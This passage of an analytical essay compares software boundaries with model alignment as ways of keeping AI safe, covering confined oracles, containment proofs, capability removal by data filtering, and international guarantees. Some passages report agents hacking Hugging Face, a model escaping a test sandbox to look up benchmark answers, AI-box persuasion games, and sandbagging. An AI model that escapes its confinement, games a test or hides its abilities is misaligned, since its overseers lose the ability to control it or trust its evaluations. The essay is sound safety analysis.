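A model with no tools can still deceive its users, give them bad advice or write flawed code that they then run. Suppose a clinic uses a model that only answers doctors' questions. If it recommends ten times the correct dose and a nurse gives the patient that dose, the model has caused serious harm through text alone. Moon and Varshney accept this limit and place truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside their method's scope.

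A defender of boundaries can reply that the clinic should put a boundary where people act on the model's answer. An infusion pump can block any dose above a set maximum, whoever suggested it. The clinic can run the model's code in a sandbox, and can also require a machine-checked proof with the code. Checking the proof doesn't depend on the model's motives, so the clinic could safely accept code from a model it distrusted, but only with respect to the properties in the specification.

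This reply works when someone can check an answer more easily than produce it. The pump will catch a tenfold overdose, but not a poor choice between two common drugs at normal doses. Advice about a lawsuit or a business strategy is even harder to check, because the client may not find out for years, if ever, whether it was good. For such questions, users have to rely on the skill and honesty of the model or of another adviser.

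### Confined oracles

Philosophers and AI researchers debated a similar arrangement, the *oracle*, long before agents existed. An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

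Much of the debate was about whether an oracle could talk its keeper into releasing it. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this with a text-only role-playing game. He played the confined AI, and a volunteer who had insisted that no AI could persuade them played the keeper. Yudkowsky won the first two games and one of three later games with more money at stake. The games are weak evidence, because he never released the transcripts and a volunteer in a game has less reason to resist than an employee guarding a dangerous machine, but they do count against being certain that a keeper would hold out.

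In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two safer kinds of oracle, one of which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have written in advance. Choosing one of 1,024 answers conveys 10 bits, far too little for a persuasive speech. But limiting the amount of information doesn't limit the harm it can do. If the list contains 1,024 possible medicines and one is poisonous, the oracle can still choose the poison, so people have to test whatever it chooses.

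Their other design rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. On those occasions, the system hides the answer and later compares it with what happened. The oracle then has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers, provided it cares only about the reward. The design is therefore a way of shaping dispositions, even though it belongs to the literature on confinement.

### Does undecidability rule out containment?

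In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containing a very capable AI is mathematically impossible. They relied on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, a program that could tell whether any other program would ever harm people. Take any harmless calculation, and build a new program that does two things:

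1. It runs the calculation.
2. If the calculation stops, it does something harmful.

The new program is harmful exactly when the calculation stops. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether the calculation stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but a boundary doesn't need a perfect harm checker. Suppose a program runs a calculation and, if the calculation stops, tries to delete a clinic's patient records. The software at the boundary doesn't have to predict whether the calculation will stop, because it blocks the deletion if the program requests it. Moon and Varshney's theorem likewise doesn't depend on any prediction about the model. The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that rejects every program it cannot show to be safe, including many harmless ones.

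The same difficulty arises if the boundary has to judge content. Suppose an oracle's answer is a program, and the person who asked plans to run it with full access to the clinic's computers. The boundary would need the impossible checker to decide in general whether such an answer is safe to release. Restricting the computer that runs the program avoids this problem.

### Combinations of permitted actions

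Harmless actions can add up to a harmful result. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to $1,000 without approval. The agent could make 40 payments of $950, for a total of $38,000, without breaking the rule.

The company can fix this with a rule that accounts for earlier actions. Under Moon and Varshney's method, for example, the framework could keep a running total and stop the agent at $2,000 a day. But 100 agents with separate totals could still spend $200,000 a day between them. The agents need a shared total, so one boundary has to surround all of them.

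An agent with 20 permitted actions can perform over 10 trillion different sequences of ten, too many for any designer to examine. But a designer who can describe the bad result doesn't have to list the ways to reach it. For example, a proof that no more than $2,000 can leave the account in a day covers every sequence.

Some bad results are hard to describe in terms software can check. An agent that schedules job interviews could give certain applicants the worst times and the latest reminders. Each step is permitted, and the unfairness appears only in the pattern. An auditor might find the pattern in the records months later, but by then the company has hired someone else. Preventing this unfairness depends largely on how the agent is disposed to treat applicants.

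### Commercial pressure on the boundary

Narrow permissions reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete, so companies have a reason to widen them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a "tool". It would work like a map program, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that systems able to act on their own would be more useful, so companies that built them would outcompete companies that built tools.

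Events since then have mostly supported Branwen. For example, Anthropic made auto mode, rather than approval prompts, the default on most Claude Code plans.

Companies' safety policies are under similar pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Several companies also judged risk relative to what their competitors were doing, which could allow all of them to lower their standards together.

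These policies cover much more than agents' permissions, but a decision to keep an agent's permissions narrow is vulnerable in the same way. The limits restrain the model but not the company, which can change them. Unless someone outside the company can block the change, the guarantee that the model can't exceed those limits lasts only as long as the company keeps its promise to leave them in place.

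Moon and Varshney reply that the list of permitted actions is at least visible, so people can contest it. A reviewer can see that a company has added "run any command" but may not notice that retraining has changed a model's dispositions. Customers who use attestation could refuse the new version. This is an advantage, but customers may themselves ask for wider permissions because they want the agent to do more work.

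### When the model is good at breaking boundaries

Unlike a reactor, which doesn't try to hold up its control rods, a capable model may try to get around its boundary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny the next month for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online.

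Moon and Varshney answer that a more capable model still cannot defeat a proof. It could escape only where the running software differs from its specification, or where the specification leaves something out. Engineers can trace and repair such gaps, but they have no equally dependable way to repair a bad disposition. This is a good answer for harms that people can recover from, but repair comes too late if the first escape does irreversible damage.

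The chance of harm is the chance that the model attempts it multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The substitution argument depends on the chance of success being zero, in which case it doesn't matter how often the model tries. If the chance of success is one in 1,000, a model that tries half as often is half as likely to cause harm, so its dispositions still matter.

A persistent model can also try many times. If it makes 1,000 attempts, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since they all fail if the boundary has no flaw, but the developer usually doesn't know whether the boundary is flawed.

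### Removing the skill

Developers can also try to make a model incapable of the harm by keeping the necessary knowledge out of it. This is especially attractive for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can then run the model without any boundary and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Existing protections added after a model's main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining.

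O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the training data works better. They chose a set of biology topics that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to knowledge about biological weapons. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
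2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the terms. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that didn't show the possible answers, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models with the best protections added after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid those added protections but didn't teach the filtered models the missing material.

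O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this enough to stop a determined attacker. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get, since the data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create.

The filtered models also did well on questions about the unwanted topics when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen topic, stopped them from using such passages, but no defence withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, warns that a model can regain a missing capability through online search. A developer who relies on missing knowledge therefore also has to block the model's access to that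 knowledge. However, a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory method, but hardly any to be abusive or go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can remove some dangerous skills but cannot replace alignment.

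### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. During that training, the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training text and security tasks in the practice exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept general programming tasks.

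Moonshot then tested how often the model could turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software into a working attack, with three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still very capable at hacking, and more attempts could make up the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, five attempts instead of three would raise its score to about 94%. The true gain would be smaller, because the model probably can't complete some tasks in any number of attempts.

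Moonshot says it wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at hacking. But the removal clearly failed to create an inability.

Timing may explain part of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models, whereas Moonshot started with a model that could already solve a third of the tasks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in its initial training. The subject probably matters too, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, while the biology test covered particular facts that appear in relatively few documents.

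Even early filtering might miss something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that an early language model showed some ability in French although its training data seemed to contain hardly any French. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that filtering has had mixed results and treats it as an open question whether models can learn dangerous skills from harmless text.

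### Why a missing skill is hard to verify

An engineer can show that a server has no internet connection by inspecting its cables, radios and software. Covert channels complicate this, but people designed the system and can list its parts. Nobody can yet read a complete list of a model's skills from its parameters, so evidence that a skill is missing has to come from testing the model's behaviour, as Lee and colleagues observe.

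These tests have the same weakness as Anderson's tiger teams, because they show only what the testers managed to elicit. A model may fail a task because the testers worded the request badly, allowed too few attempts or left out a useful tool. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what their models might do in the worst case.

Even a large number of failed attempts gives limited assurance. By the rule of three, 1,000 attempts without a success show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. If users make a million such attempts, up to about 3,000 could still succeed. The bound also applies only to attempts like those tested, and an attacker can try something else.

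Tests can also make a model look more skilled than it is. On the original four-choice biology test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had to remove the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

A model might also hide a skill by failing on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Stelling and colleagues list it among the ways advanced AI could undermine companies' risk management. Ordinary tests can't show that a skill is missing unless the model is doing its best, so testers who rely on them for this still have to trust the model's disposition.

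Retraining is a better test because it depends less on the model's cooperation. A suppressed skill tends to return after a little retraining, so a model that still performs poorly after 10,000 steps probably never had it. This is strong evidence about the training material and method the testers used, but a better method might produce the skill in fewer steps.

### Guarantees between states

Governments may want inability guarantees from each other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States is about to develop AI so powerful that other countries fear for their survival. A rival might attack first to stop its development. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use the AI to destroy or subjugate them.

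Promises would be especially weak in this situation. A country that cares about its reputation or its trade today might stop caring once it is far stronger than everyone else. Its leaders could also be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest therefore discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, actions a country could take now that would make it very difficult or impossible for it to threaten others' survival later.

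Such a guarantee could take two forms. The United States could build only AI that lacks certain capabilities, such as designing new weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build AI that has these capabilities but refuses to use them, even on government orders. The second form reverses the substitution argument, because the government's inability would depend on the model's disposition. It would also be fragile, since anyone with access to the model's parameters can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

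Rivals would have to verify two claims:

- The American AI systems they know about lack the dangerous capabilities, or would reliably refuse to use them.
- The United States has no other highly capable AI systems that they don't know about.

Inspectors checking the known systems would face all the difficulties of proving that a skill is missing, and the United States would probably want to keep its training methods secret from them. Remote attestation might help show which model a declared data centre is running. But its owner would be the party under suspicion, and would have physical access to the machines and possibly influence over the chip makers.

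Attestation could not reveal an undeclared data centre. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large quantities of computing hardware across the country. Another proposal is to build limits into AI chips, but its designers expect the technology to take several years.

Even perfect verification of today's systems would leave gaps. An AI that cannot design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that people use to build weapons. It might also help to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help create a successor unless the successor keeps the guarantee. But if each generation had a 95% chance of passing it on, the guarantee would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Patell and Guest also warn that fixing the behaviour of all future systems could make mistakes harder to correct or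 lock in bad principles.

Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees speculative, but they point out that partial reassurance may be enough. Rivals don't know whether AI could give any country a decisive advantage, or whether the United States would abuse it, so a measure that only reduces their fear could keep them from starting a war.

### The division of labour

Advocates of boundaries and advocates of alignment agree more than the idea of replacing one with the other suggests. Moon and Varshney recommend combining their method with sandboxing and alignment, and they rely on alignment for honesty and resistance to manipulation. Stelling and colleagues describe safety cases based on a model's inability, the controls around it or its alignment, so people who write safety cases already treat all three as legitimate.

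Both sides could accept much the same plan for a hospital's agent. Ordinary software would prevent the agent from deleting records or sending them to strangers. The developer would train it to give honest advice and treat patients fairly, and staff would check the advice where they could. If the developer had little confidence in the agent's dispositions, the hospital would give it a narrower job.

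Moon and Varshney argue that alignment will become harder to verify as models improve, while whether software matches its specification does not depend on how capable the model is. Bostrom took nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligence*. He regarded limits on capability as at best temporary, and thought people would eventually have to shape what an AI wants unless they planned to keep it confined forever.

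Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took a position between these in 2024. They argued that developers could probably control the first very powerful models even if those models were working against them, but that this would not remain true of models far more capable than people. On their view, boundaries give researchers time to work on alignment, and the dispute is partly about how much time. Moon and Varshney's theorem cannot settle this, because it also depends on kernels, chips and people that the proof does not cover.
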